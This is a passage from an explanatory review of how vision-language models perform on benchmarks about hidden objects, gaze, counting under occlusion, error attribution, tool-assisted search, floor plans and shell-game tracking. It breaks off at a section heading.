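
The scenes in Chen and colleagues' SceneFunRI test have no players to hint at where the target is. The targets, such as sockets and door handles, are at the hardest level of visibility, where the object leaves no trace in the picture. Chen and colleagues started from three-dimensional scans of 230 scenes and selected video frames where the target was within the camera's view but completely blocked, which gave 1,232 candidate tasks. People then removed duplicates and tasks where the evidence was too weak or pointed to several places, leaving 855.

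The model answers by drawing a box on the picture. Its answer counts as a success if

B_target ⊂ B_answer and 1 − A_answer / A_image > 0.75

B_target is the box around the hidden object, B_answer is the model's box, and the A terms are areas. To pass this test, mentioned earlier, the model's box must contain the whole target and cover less than a quarter of the picture. People passed 66% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 15%. Qwen3.5-122B, the best open model, passed 12.6% of the time. Three models trained specially for spatial reasoning scored between 6% and 11%, no better than ordinary Qwen models of about the same size.

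Blind guessing could achieve higher scores than these models did. If small targets were equally likely to be anywhere, always drawing the largest allowed box would succeed almost a quarter of the time. The models probably drew much tighter boxes, as they would around a visible object, so their scores partly reflect box size.

People succeeded with small boxes. Chen and colleagues also measured the average distance between the corners of the answer and the corners of the target, on a scale where 100 is the full width or height of the picture. People averaged 13.4. A box a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the picture would score about 14 even if centred exactly on a tiny target. So people's boxes typically covered about 4% of the picture or less, and a blind guess with a box that small would succeed about 4% of the time.

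The same measure helps explain what happened when Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. This table gives the success rate in per cent, with the corner distance in brackets (lower is better).

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to consider only hidden regions | Given hints about usual places | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.2 (28.7) | 25.0 (31.9) | 5.3 (28.1) | 13.9 (28.8) |
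| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.0 (38.9) | 16.7 (37.1) | 8.4 (35.2) | 16.8 (34.3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.6 (43.4) | 5.7 (45.7) | 7.0 (41.9) | 7.1 (39.6) |

Telling Gemini to ignore everything visible raised its success rate by ten points but made its corner distance slightly worse, as would happen if it drew larger boxes in much the same places. With the hints, its success rate fell by two thirds and its corner distance barely changed, as would happen if its boxes had shrunk. Box size could therefore explain most of these changes in success rate, though Chen and colleagues take gains like the first as a sign of latent ability that the plain prompt doesn't elicit.

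Qwen3.5-27B is a better example of a model with untapped ability. When it reasoned step by step, its success rate doubled and its boxes got closer to the targets. Chen and colleagues point out that the Qwen models don't write out their reasoning unless they are in thinking mode, whereas Gemini already does. Gemma did a little worse with every added instruction. Using a single prompt can therefore make one model look much weaker than it is and another look slightly better.

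The hints were general knowledge, for example that sockets are often in corners or behind furniture. They mostly didn't help, which suggests the models weren't failing because they didn't know the usual places. Chen and colleagues suspect that models understand the description but can't match it to the right region of the picture. GPT-4.1 mini's ball "above the net" looks like the same problem. People who think of reasoning as several separate abilities would predict this kind of failure.

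In some of the errors, the models seem to have looked for a visible object that resembled the hidden target, rather than guessing the target's usual place. When the task was to plug something into the socket near the washbasin, two Qwen models marked a power switch that was in plain view. When the task was to unplug the lamp, several models marked the wrong socket.

Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash rule places out. They split the picture into two halves, asked which was less likely to contain the target, discarded that half, and repeated this on what was left. After four rounds, Gemini's corner distance was lower than when it answered directly. Smaller boxes reduce this distance somewhat automatically, but discarding halves at random would leave it at around 50, so Gemini's choices were better than chance. However, it kept discarding regions after it no longer had good reasons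 to.

### Reading where a person is looking

To find the missing ball, a model has to combine the players' gaze, posture and positions with knowledge of the sport. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested gaze alone in *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (2025). They took 900 photographs of a person at a table with two to four objects on it and asked which object the person was looking at. People were right 91% of the time. Of 111 VLMs, 94 did no better than random guessing, which would score about 42% because many of the photographs had only two or three objects.

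The test conditions probably made the models look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues asked directly for the letter of the answer, which discouraged reasoning, and told the models they could "select randomly" if they didn't know. In a second experiment with five of the best models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the researchers removed this suggestion from some prompts. The five models were right about half the time.

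The models weren't simply guessing, because their advantage over chance shrank when there were more objects or the objects were closer together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models used the direction of the head and ignored the eyes. Human participants did worse when they saw the person from the side, where the eyes are harder to read, while the models showed no clear difference between the side and front views. This is weak support for the suggestion, because the sample was too small to rule out such a difference in the models.

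These models, too, were mostly from 2024 and early 2025. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to mark the point that someone in an ordinary photograph was looking at. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were off in direction by 16.4 degrees on average, GPT-5.4's by 22.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 29.9, compared with 11.0 for one person's answers. Ordinary extra training on gaze examples cut Qwen's error to 14.2 degrees.

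*LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 VLMs on about 8,000 questions. One task was to say which of four directions a person was looking in. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 79% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, scored 24%, about chance. After Tang and colleagues added components for gaze to it and trained it on 303,000 examples, it scored 86%. The test questions come from the same image collections as the training data, which helps their model, but it also did well on two collections it hadn't trained on.

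Zhang and colleagues found that bigger and newer models were hardly any better at reading gaze, and took this as a sign of a basic limitation in the models' design. The later results are evidence against such a limitation. General-purpose models have improved, and a small one can learn most of the skill from a few hundred thousand examples.

Following one person's gaze is easier than finding the ball. In most of these photographs, the thing the person is looking at is visible, so a model can pick a noticeable object in roughly the right direction. With the ball gone, the model has to work out where several players' lines of sight meet, even though nothing is visible there. Wang and colleagues also asked models whether two people were looking at the same thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 on F1, which combines how many of the true cases a model finds with how many of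 its "yes" answers are right. Half the pairs were looking at the same thing, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. A specialised gaze model scored 0.82.

The grid in Spot the Ball may also have made the task harder for the models. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to name the grid cell a person was looking at, it was right 12.4% of the time with 16 cells, about twice chance, and 2.5% of the time with 64 cells, where chance is 1.6%. It did better when it could give coordinates. Balamurugan and colleagues drew their grid and its labels on the picture, which should help, but with 60 cells, some of their models' errors may still have been errors in naming the cell.

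### When a habit is a sensible guess

Guessing near a player 90% of the time when only 52% of the balls are there sounds like a mistake, but it can be the best strategy. Suppose that the areas near players take up a quarter of the picture, or 15 of the 60 cells (this share is invented). Each of those cells is then

(0.52 / 15) / (0.48 / 45) = 3.25

times as likely to contain the ball as a cell elsewhere. Someone who couldn't make out anything else about the scene should guess near a player every time. Choosing a random cell near a player would be right about 0.52 × 2.26 / 15 = 8% of the time, twice as often as choosing any cell at random.

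The 90% figure suggests that the models got little from the other evidence, though it doesn't show that they used their prior badly. A viewer who could read the players' eyes and bodies would have reason to guess somewhere other than the usual place more often. People did, and they were right more often, so they were probably using something in the pictures to make those guesses.

Sometimes a picture adds little information, and a guess based on prior knowledge, such as the usual size of a chair, is hard to beat. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) asked models to estimate the real size of objects from a single photograph, where a small object close to the camera can look the same as a large one farther away. On one of its two sets of photographs, ChatGPT 5.5 without any images did better than every open VLM with them. On the other set, only the two largest open models beat it.

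*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested whether a model's habits can be suppressed separately from its use of visual evidence. It studied three VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, on cases where the image contradicted what the model would expect from language alone. The researchers took a part of the model's internal activity associated with the expectation and set it to its average value. In LLaVA-1.5, this reversed 23.9% of the answers that had followed the expectation, and doing the same to a part associated with the images reversed exactly as many. The other two models gave similar results, so the experiment found no habit that could be suppressed separately. This is only one way of looking for one, but the result fits the idea that models weigh expectations and evidence together, as Barua and colleagues' rule for text and images also suggests.

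As with the thump in the two-box example, changing the evidence would help to distinguish a shortcut from a sensible use of a prior. For the missing ball, testers could use two frames taken a second or two apart in the same rally, with the same players and court but the ball in a different place. A model that only guesses the usual places would choose nearly the same cell in both frames, while a model that uses cues from the players would change its guess. Blurring the players' heads and arms should then push the second model's guesses back towards the usual places, because it would have only the prior to use.

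Scoring should also give credit for reasonable misses. The 50 people who saw each picture made 150 guesses in total, which give a rough estimate of how likely each cell looks to a person. Balamurugan and colleagues compared models with people in this way, measuring how far a model's guesses would have to move across the grid to match people's. They conclude that the models used different strategies from people, rather than noisier versions of the same ones. Repeating the comparison with current models on pairs of frames would show whether that is still true.

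## Missing the clues or failing to draw the conclusion

GPT-4.1 mini described the players correctly but then put the missing volleyball in the wrong place. A model that hadn't noticed the players could have made the same mistake, but better vision would help only the second model. One way to tell these errors apart is to state the clues in the question.

### Counting cups behind a black box

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests VLMs on pictures of objects in regular patterns, such as cups in a grid, with a black box covering part of each picture. VLMs must say how many objects there are in total, assuming that the pattern continues behind the box. To do this, a model has to see the visible objects correctly and then infer how many are hidden. The test has 924 photographs and 1,250 computer-made images of 5 to 15 dots or squares, and every image also comes in a version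 without the box.

The error on one image is

|true number − answer| / (true number + answer)

and the score is the average over all images. A model that gives no usable number gets an error of 100%. One photograph shows 16 cups in four rows of four, and GPT-4o answered 21, so its error was 5 / 37 = 13.5%. GPT-4o explained that it saw three rows of five cups and that the box hid two more columns, which makes 3 × 7 = 21. No row in a four-by-four grid can show five cups, so GPT-4o had misread the visible part before it guessed at the rest.

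Three students had an average error of 3.8% on 100 covered photographs and 0.9% on 100 covered computer-made images. GPT-4o, the best of six VLMs from 2024 and early 2025, had errors of 14.8% and 9.7%, respectively.

GPT-4o's error on the photographs was already 13.3% without the box, and covering some of the objects with the box added only 1.4 points. This small increase could mean that GPT-4o is good at inferring hidden objects, or that its counts were too inaccurate for the hidden objects to matter much. For example, a model that counts five cups too many and leaves out five hidden ones gets a perfect score.

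The computer-made images are more informative because GPT-4o counted better on them. They have 10 objects on average, with 2.73 behind the box. A model that counted the visible objects perfectly and ignored the rest would have an error of roughly 2.73 / (10 + 7.27) = 16%. GPT-4o's error was 9.7%, so it must have inferred some of the hidden objects. Four of the other five models had errors above 16%.

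Pothiraj and colleagues also tested CountGD, a program that counts visible objects and can't reason about hidden ones. On the 149 photographs where the comparison was fair, CountGD beat every VLM, even with the box in place. When the researchers put CountGD's count into the VLMs' prompts, the VLMs improved but still did worse than CountGD alone. On average, the VLMs' adjustments for hidden objects made the count less accurate.

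### Putting the clues into the question

Pothiraj and colleagues then gave three of the models the positions of the objects as text. In one photograph, the box leaves six cans visible, at these coordinates:

(59, 43), (219, 38), (356, 43), (522, 36), (63, 180), (73, 335)

The first four cans form a row, and the last two continue the first column downwards. That makes four columns and three rows, or 12 cans, which is correct. A model given this list doesn't have to find the cans in the picture, but it still has to work out the pattern. In another version of the test, the list also included the hidden cans, so the model only had to count the entries. In a third, an image generator replaced the black box with a prediction of what was behind it.

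The table gives each model's average error on the photographs, in per cent.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | InternVL2 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with nothing covered | 13.3 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| Photograph with the black box | 14.8 | 32.9 | 29.3 |
| The same, plus positions of the visible objects | 9.2 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| The same, plus positions of all objects | 2.9 | 17.5 | 9.6 |
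| Photograph with the box painted over | 15.9 | 31.1 | 22.6 |

Giving GPT-4o the positions of the visible objects removed 5.6 points of its error, which roughly measures how much came from misreading the visible part. Adding the positions of the hidden objects removed another 6.3 points, which came from failing to work out what the box covered. The last 2.9 points are mistakes in counting a list. So missing clues and failing to draw conclusions from them contributed about equally to GPT-4o's error. For InternVL2, more than half of the error remained when the model had the position of every object, so it was bad at counting even without a picture.

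Given a list of the visible objects' positions, GPT-4o counted better on a partly covered photograph than it had on the complete one without a list. This is strong evidence that its vision seriously limited its performance.

The split is only approximate because giving the model a list of coordinates changes the task. Pothiraj and colleagues point out that finding a pattern in numbers is closer to a maths problem than to visual reasoning, and a model may be better at one than the other. The painted-over version kept the task visual but is a weaker test because the image generator sometimes got the pattern wrong.

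Counting is still hard for much newer models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), whose tested models include GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on counting questions ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and for 61.8% of those questions, no model answered correctly. HumanSightBench and CAPTURE use different questions and scoring, so these figures don't show whether models have improved since CAPTURE.

### Sorting wrong answers by cause

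In most tests, the clues can't all be written into the question, so researchers have instead tried to work out why models fail by studying their wrong answers. The largest such analysis is part of Humanity's Sixth Sense, Guo and colleagues' test of what pictures and silent videos imply. Its 522 questions are open-ended, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every required fact.

Twenty people got 93.1% of the questions right, including 85.7% of the 63 they said they were unsure about. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models in the paper, scored 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since taken the lead with 55.4% on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, the test's publisher, but the difference is within the margin of error.

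Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models into three groups. In 53% of them, the model misread something the picture shows (perception). In 41%, it missed or misread something the picture only implies (latent inference). In 5%, it had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion (reasoning). The paper also combines perception and latent inference into a single figure of 94%, which doesn't help distinguish poor sight from poor inference.

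Even the separate figures depend on where one draws the line, as the detailed causes show.

| What went wrong | Share of wrong answers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 19.9% | Perception |
| Misread which way something was facing | 12.0% | Perception |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2% | Perception |
| Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 9.1% | Perception |
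| Missed the decisive clue | 21.3% | Latent inference |
| Misread a hidden quantity, a movement or an intention | 19.7% | Latent inference |
| Got a viewpoint, line of sight or consequence wrong | 5.3% | Reasoning |

The most common cause, missing the decisive clue, is in the latent inference group. But a model that overlooks a clue in the picture has failed to see it, at least in the ordinary sense, and moving this cause to perception raises perception's share to about 75%. The two causes involving size and depth could instead count as inference, because a flat picture doesn't show either directly and a viewer has to infer them from things like shadows and familiar objects. If those two move and the missed clues stay where they are, perception's share falls to 32%.

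The labelling method is a bigger problem. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 choose the cause of each error from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, without the picture or the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged about 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, which is very little to diagnose an error from.

One question shows a small robot and asks what would have to happen for it to move by itself. The robot is upside down, so someone would have to turn it over. GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels. We can't tell from this answer whether GPT-6 Sol failed to notice that the robot was upside down or noticed but didn't see why that mattered.

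Another question asks whether two more books would fit in front of a separator on a library shelf. GPT-6 Astra said no, because the last book was almost touching the separator. The correct answer is yes, because someone could push the leaning books upright and close the gaps between them. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), the announcement from Elorian, which developed the test with Scale AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said no on all three attempts. A model could make this mistake even if it measured every gap correctly, because it might not think of moving the books.

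The 58 questions about hidden or invisible things, such as objects out of view or an object's weight, are the closest to the closed-box game. Among wrong answers to these questions, 44% came from misjudging an invisible quantity from its visible effect, for example how tight a rope is from how much it sags. This was the most common cause, while missed clues accounted for 19%. Failures of inference therefore seem to matter more for hidden things than for the test as a whole, although the labels have the same weakness here.

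### Right on one try and wrong on the next

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) sorted wrong answers to much easier questions by cause. One such question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The labeller, Claude Fable 5.2, was also given the picture, which makes its labels more credible. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second labeller, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to perception and chose the same cause as the first 84% of the time. In 16% of the cases, the error involved something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as keys bunched on a ring.

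These figures come from questions that need little reasoning, so we would expect most of the errors to be in seeing. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong. The 73% is good evidence that seeing is still a weak point, but it doesn't measure how often models fail to draw the right conclusion from what they see.

The test is more useful for another reason, which is that the researchers asked every question six times. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16. For one question that a model got right c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

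(c/6) × ((c−1)/5) × ((c−2)/4) × ((c−3)/3)

The score for a group is the product of this figure across its four variants. A model that fails once in six tries on one variant gets 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3 for that variant, so it gets only a third of the credit for the group even if it is perfect on the other three. On this measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 63.0%, although it was right 91.2% of the time on a single try.

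Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. On the questions with mixed results, the model was able to see what it needed but sometimes didn't. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't see something, and the analysis of Humanity's Sixth Sense used only first attempts.

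Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which separates errors in seeing from errors in inferring without anyone labelling them. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low reduced its 16-out-of-16 score from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. If the vision errors had come from hasty conclusions, more reasoning should have fixed more of them.

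More reasoning did help on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where the questions need more inference, though not for every model. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest added 8 to 16 points to GPT-6 Astra's score in each of the test's four areas. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores changed by −1 to +6 points.

People and models also do well on different kinds of question. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on maths and rule-following (76%), while models were least accurate on vision (83%) and most accurate on maths (98%). But the newest models are catching up on vision. GPT-6.2 Astra's 16-out-of-16 score on vision questions was 90.2%, compared with 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

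### Looking for evidence that nobody mentioned

A model can see details well and still miss a clue because it never looks for one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position: The Systemic Lack of Agency in Visual Reasoning*, argue that this is the main problem. A person who has to estimate the height of a bottle in a photograph looks around for something of known size, such as an identity card lying next to it. Huang and colleagues think a VLM mostly attends to the bottle, because the question mentions it, and then gives a typical bottle height. They use the word agency for the habit of searching for evidence without being told to.

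One test of this uses questions that name only the target, not the object that would help estimate it. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. People were correct 66% of the time on average, while GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025, scored 47%. The gap was larger for lengths, where people scored 40% and GPT-5.2 14%.

Huang and colleagues first checked whether the models had the necessary skills. When asked directly, models recognised the helpful objects more than 99% of the time. The commercial models knew the relevant facts about these objects, such as the size of a standard card, 96% of the time, and the smallest open models did so 75% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that lack of ability can't explain most of the failures.

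They then had six models write out their reasoning on ten cluttered pictures. The models gave 50 wrong answers out of 60. In 39 of these, the reasoning never mentioned the useful clue. In 7, the model mentioned the clue but didn't connect it to the question, and in 4 it got the calculation wrong. This fits the argument, though a model may notice things it doesn't write down.

The next experiment used the same ten pictures but added hints in steps. The researchers told the models which object to look at, then which property of it mattered, and finally gave them the measurements. Medium-sized models improved, but the large models did not, and some got worse. If the large models had failed only because they didn't look in the right place, telling them where to look should have removed most of their errors.

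Huang and colleagues suggest that the hints conflicted with what the large models had already learned about the objects. If so, those models had the evidence but failed to draw the conclusion from it. With only ten pictures, a single answer changes a model's score by ten points, so neither experiment is strong evidence.

### What happens when models can search

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence because they gave models a way to search for clues. They ran four models inside Claude Code and Codex, which let a model work in many steps and use tools to enlarge part of a picture or extract more frames from a video. The table shows the results on 388 of the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

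| Model | Program | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Typical number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 14 |

All four models improved with the tools, and the models that searched the most improved the most. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that models miss evidence they could have found. But the two Claude models also wrote 12 to 14 times as much reasoning with the tools as without them, so some of their gain may come from longer reasoning. GPT-6 Astra gained about five points without writing more reasoning, so its gain probably came from looking again.

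In one example, Claude Opus 5 had to infer from a 30-second video which team had probably won a rugby match. Without tools, it saw a player in white kneeling, took this as a sign of defeat, and answered that the other team had won. With tools, it extracted frames from the few seconds after the final whistle at up to eight per second, enlarged the players, and correctly answered that the team in white had won, because several of its players had raised their arms.

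Searching reduced some kinds of error much more than others. Across the four models, wrong answers fell from 944 to 759. Missed clues fell from 154 to 110 and misidentified objects from 181 to 147. But errors from mistaking an overlap in the picture for alignment in space barely changed, from 102 to 101, and reasoning errors rose from 47 to 56.

Enlarging a flat picture doesn't add depth, so correcting those errors takes inference. In another example, a light bulb hangs near a bald man, and the question is where it would land if it fell. The bulb isn't lighting his face, so it must be hanging behind him. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly said it would land behind him. With tools, it accurately measured the bulb's position to the pixel, drew a vertical line down the picture that crossed the man's head, and wrongly concluded that the bulb would land on his head. It had noted that the bulb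 might be hanging further back, but dismissed the idea because it misread the lighting.

More searching is therefore not always better. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 took 81 steps on a typical question it got wrong and 67 on one it got right, probably in part because harder questions take longer. On Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images where models have similar tools, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%.

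### Drawing a floor plan from photographs

On at least one task that requires a lot of inference, the best model now does as well as people. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives a model about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and asks for a floor plan. No single photograph shows the plan, so the model has to work out which views belong to the same room and where each doorway leads. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497, and GPT-5.5, one of the best models when the test came out in May 2026, scored 0.362.

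Half of the score measures whether the right rooms connect. This half is the number of connections that appear in both the model's plan and the real one, divided by the number that appear in either. If each plan has six connections and they share four, the result is 4 / 8 = 0.5. The rest of the score depends on things like the number of rooms and doors. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that random plans score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. On this scale, neither people nor Gemini 4 Carbon came close to perfect.

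The results also help to separate perception from inference. When the test came out, all the models scored about 90% on the number of rooms, and strong models differed from weak ones mainly in how well they worked out the connections. Much of the recent progress has therefore probably been in inference, which suggests that models need more than better perception.

The tie with people is weaker evidence than it looks. People drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the two scores don't cover the same set. The models also kept a notepad from one apartment to the next, and the best ones used it to record how apartments are usually laid out, so a model could earn some points by drawing a typical plan. A blind baseline, in which models get a list of the rooms but no photographs, would show how many points they can earn this way.

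People can also see a scene clearly and fail to draw the right conclusion. *FlowBench* (2026) tests people and models on the layout of a scene after a movement. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of question about real images, though it and the people answered different sets of questions. People did better than all the standard models on simulated scenes. People got 84% of the questions right when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer. When the movement changed which of two things was closer, they were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer they gave was the one that had been correct before the movement.

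## Keeping track of an object after it disappears

Like FlowBench, the shell game tests whether a viewer updates an answer after something moves, but it adds few other difficulties. Someone puts a ball under one of three identical cups, swaps pairs of cups several times, and asks where the ball is. Because the cups look alike, no single frame shows the answer. The viewer has to know where the ball was before a swap to work out where it is afterwards.

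Suppose the ball starts under the middle cup.

| Swap | Cups that change places | Ball before | Ball after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left and middle | middle | left |
| 2 | middle and right | left | left |
| 3 | left and right | left | right |
| 4 | middle and right | right | middle |

The ball is back where it started, but a viewer who missed swap 3 would say it was on the left. The order of the swaps also matters, so with three cups, counting how many times each pair changed places is not enough to find the ball. If swap 2 came before swap 1 and the rest stayed the same, the ball would end up on the left.

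### Five swaps in twelve seconds

Liu and Lee turned the game into a test called VET-Bench, released in March 2026. It has 50 computer-generated videos of the cup game and 50 of a card game in which the viewer has to follow the queen of hearts after it turns face down. Each video has three objects and five swaps and lasts about 12 seconds. A swap takes two seconds, so even a model that samples one frame per second gets two frames of each swap.

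Every existing model tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% on the cups game and 40% on the cards game, but with only 50 videos per game, guessing could easily have produced a score of 40%.

When the cups stayed still, most models found the ball nearly every time, so they did treat the covered ball as still being there. Their scores dropped sharply after a single swap and soon reached chance as the number of swaps increased. The Gemini 3 models, however, did badly even when nothing moved. They often located the ball correctly at the start and then described swaps that never happened.

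The models' explanations show two other kinds of error. Kimi K2.5 wrote that the cups moved around and returned to their original positions, so the ball was still under the middle one, but identical cups look that way after any series of swaps. Gemini 3 Pro listed five swaps with their times and updated the ball's position correctly after each, but some of the listed swaps did not match those in the video.

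Liu and Lee call the task easy for people, but they compare the models with random guessing, not with measured human scores. The nearest human comparison is in *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability* (Pailian, Carey and colleagues, 2020), which tested 21 adults, 21 children aged six to eight, and a grey parrot named Griffin on a live shell game. Two to four cups each hid a pompom of a different colour, and players had to track every pompom because they learned only at the end which colour to find.

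When the cups stayed still, adults were right more than 96% of the time. Their accuracy fell steadily as the number of swaps rose to four, though the swaps had little effect when there were only two pompoms. Griffin matched or beat the adults in 12 of the 14 combinations of pompoms and swaps. So people also lose track of hidden objects, at least when they have to follow three or four at once. Each VET-Bench question is about only one object, so a person can answer it by watching the right cup, without having to remember anything else.

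### Reading the swaps and combining them

In a shell game, a viewer can lose track of the ball by misreading a swap, or by reading every swap correctly but combining them wrongly. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) separated these errors with a game of ten swaps, each shown either as a short text, such as "1 swap 2", or as a still picture marking which two cups changed places.

GPT-4o named the swap correctly in every picture. But when it reasoned step by step through ten pictures, it found the ball only 36.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% when the swaps came as text. When it had to turn all the pictures into text before tracking the ball, its accuracy rose to 98.2%. The same change raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy, a newer model, from 32.4% to 91.8%.

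These models could read the swaps and combine them, but they did both reliably only when someone split the work into two stages. The large improvement from written notes fits the view that the models have an ability that something holds back. Cohen and Mooney conclude that the main limit is visual reasoning, not perception. Their evidence supports this well for their pictures, where a mark shows the swap. In a VET-Bench video, however, a model has to recognise the swap from movement, and Gemini 3 Pro failed at that stage.

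Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was also trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on text raised its text score from 37.6% to 92.2% but left its picture score at chance. Training on pictures raised its picture score to 90.4% but barely changed its text score. If the model had learned a general tracking skill, both scores should have risen.

Larger models that reason before answering had solved the ten-picture game by the end of 2025. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 100% on it and GPT-5.2 scored 99%.

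### Longer games

In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (November 2026), Dingqiang Ye and colleagues tested newer models on the same games. They also made longer cup videos, with 16 swaps, and longer picture games, with 50. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where chance is 33.3%.

| Model | Cup videos, 5 swaps | Picture games, 10 swaps | Cup videos, 16 swaps | Picture games, 50 swaps |
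|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32.0 | 36.4 | 42.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking mode | 96.0 | 97.6 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, thinking mode | 84.0 | 99.0 | 78.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary extra training | 100 | 91.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100 | 99.6 | 91.0 | 99.0 |

The researchers built RecurrentVLM by changing the memory of Qwen3.5-4B. Both this model and the ordinary Qwen3.5-4B were trained on thousands of games and answer with a single word.

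Models that answered directly still did no better than guessing. In thinking mode, models solved most of the short games, using roughly 600 to 1,000 tokens per VET-Bench video, but only GPT-6 Sol stayed accurate on the long ones. It did better on 50 pictures than on 16 filmed swaps, so its weak point is probably reading movement rather than combining swaps.

Claude's collapse is harder to explain. If it had a small, constant chance e of losing the ball at each swap and guessed from then on, its accuracy after n swaps would be

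1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − e)ⁿ

A score of 96% after five swaps means that e is about 1.2%, which predicts 88% after 16 swaps. Even if Claude's true accuracy on the short videos were only 87%, about the lowest plausible value given a sample of 50 videos, the prediction would be about 67%. Claude scored 34%, so something other than a steady rate of mistakes must lower its accuracy in long games. It may stop writing down every swap, or it may take in too few of the frames, which would be a limit on input that has little to do with reasoning.

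### How a network runs out of layers

A VLM that answers directly passes the video through a fixed stack of layers once. In an attention layer, each frame can use information about earlier frames, but only what the layers below have computed. Suppose layer 1 computes where the ball is after the first swap. Layer 1 can't use that result when it processes the second swap, but layer 2 can, so layer 2 computes where the ball is after two swaps. The third swap needs layer 3, and so on, so the number of layers limits how many swaps the model can track this way.

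A model can get around this limit by writing text. It runs all its layers again for each new word and can build on the words before it, so if it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it can use another full pass to work out the next position.

Ye and colleagues looked for this pattern inside the ordinary Qwen3.5-4B, which has eight attention layers. Its other 24 layers keep a running memory that can only hold or fade what it stores, which isn't enough to follow swaps. They trained a probe on each layer's activity to read the ball's position after every swap. The first layer where a probe could read the position was one attention layer deeper for about every two additional swaps. After about ten swaps, none of the probes could read it.

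But a network could combine swaps instead of working through them one at a time. In the four-swap example, swaps 1 and 2 together move whatever was in the middle to the left, and swaps 3 and 4 together move whatever was on the left to the middle. One layer could combine the swaps in each pair without using the ball's position, and the next could combine the two pairs, which takes two rounds instead of four. Fifty swaps would take six rounds, because 2⁶ = 64, and the model has enough layers for this, with eight attention layers.

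Liu and Lee use this kind of pairing to prove that tracking five or more identical objects is an NC¹-complete problem. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track them through videos of every length without writing out intermediate steps. The theorem doesn't rule out tracking objects through 50 swaps. It also doesn't apply to three cups, for which Liu and Lee acknowledge that shortcuts may exist.

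One of Ye and colleagues' own experiments is also evidence against a hard limit at ten swaps. They trained both models only on shell games, using twice as many games as before and including some with five cups and up to three balls. The ordinary model was then right at least 90% of the time on games of up to 30 swaps, the longest in its training. At 50 swaps its accuracy fell to between 20% and 44%, while RecurrentVLM scored between 87% and 100%.

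So an ordinary network can learn to combine 30 swaps, but what it learns fails on longer games. This is good evidence about what training tends to produce, but weaker evidence that a network this deep couldn't do the task.

### Carrying the position forward

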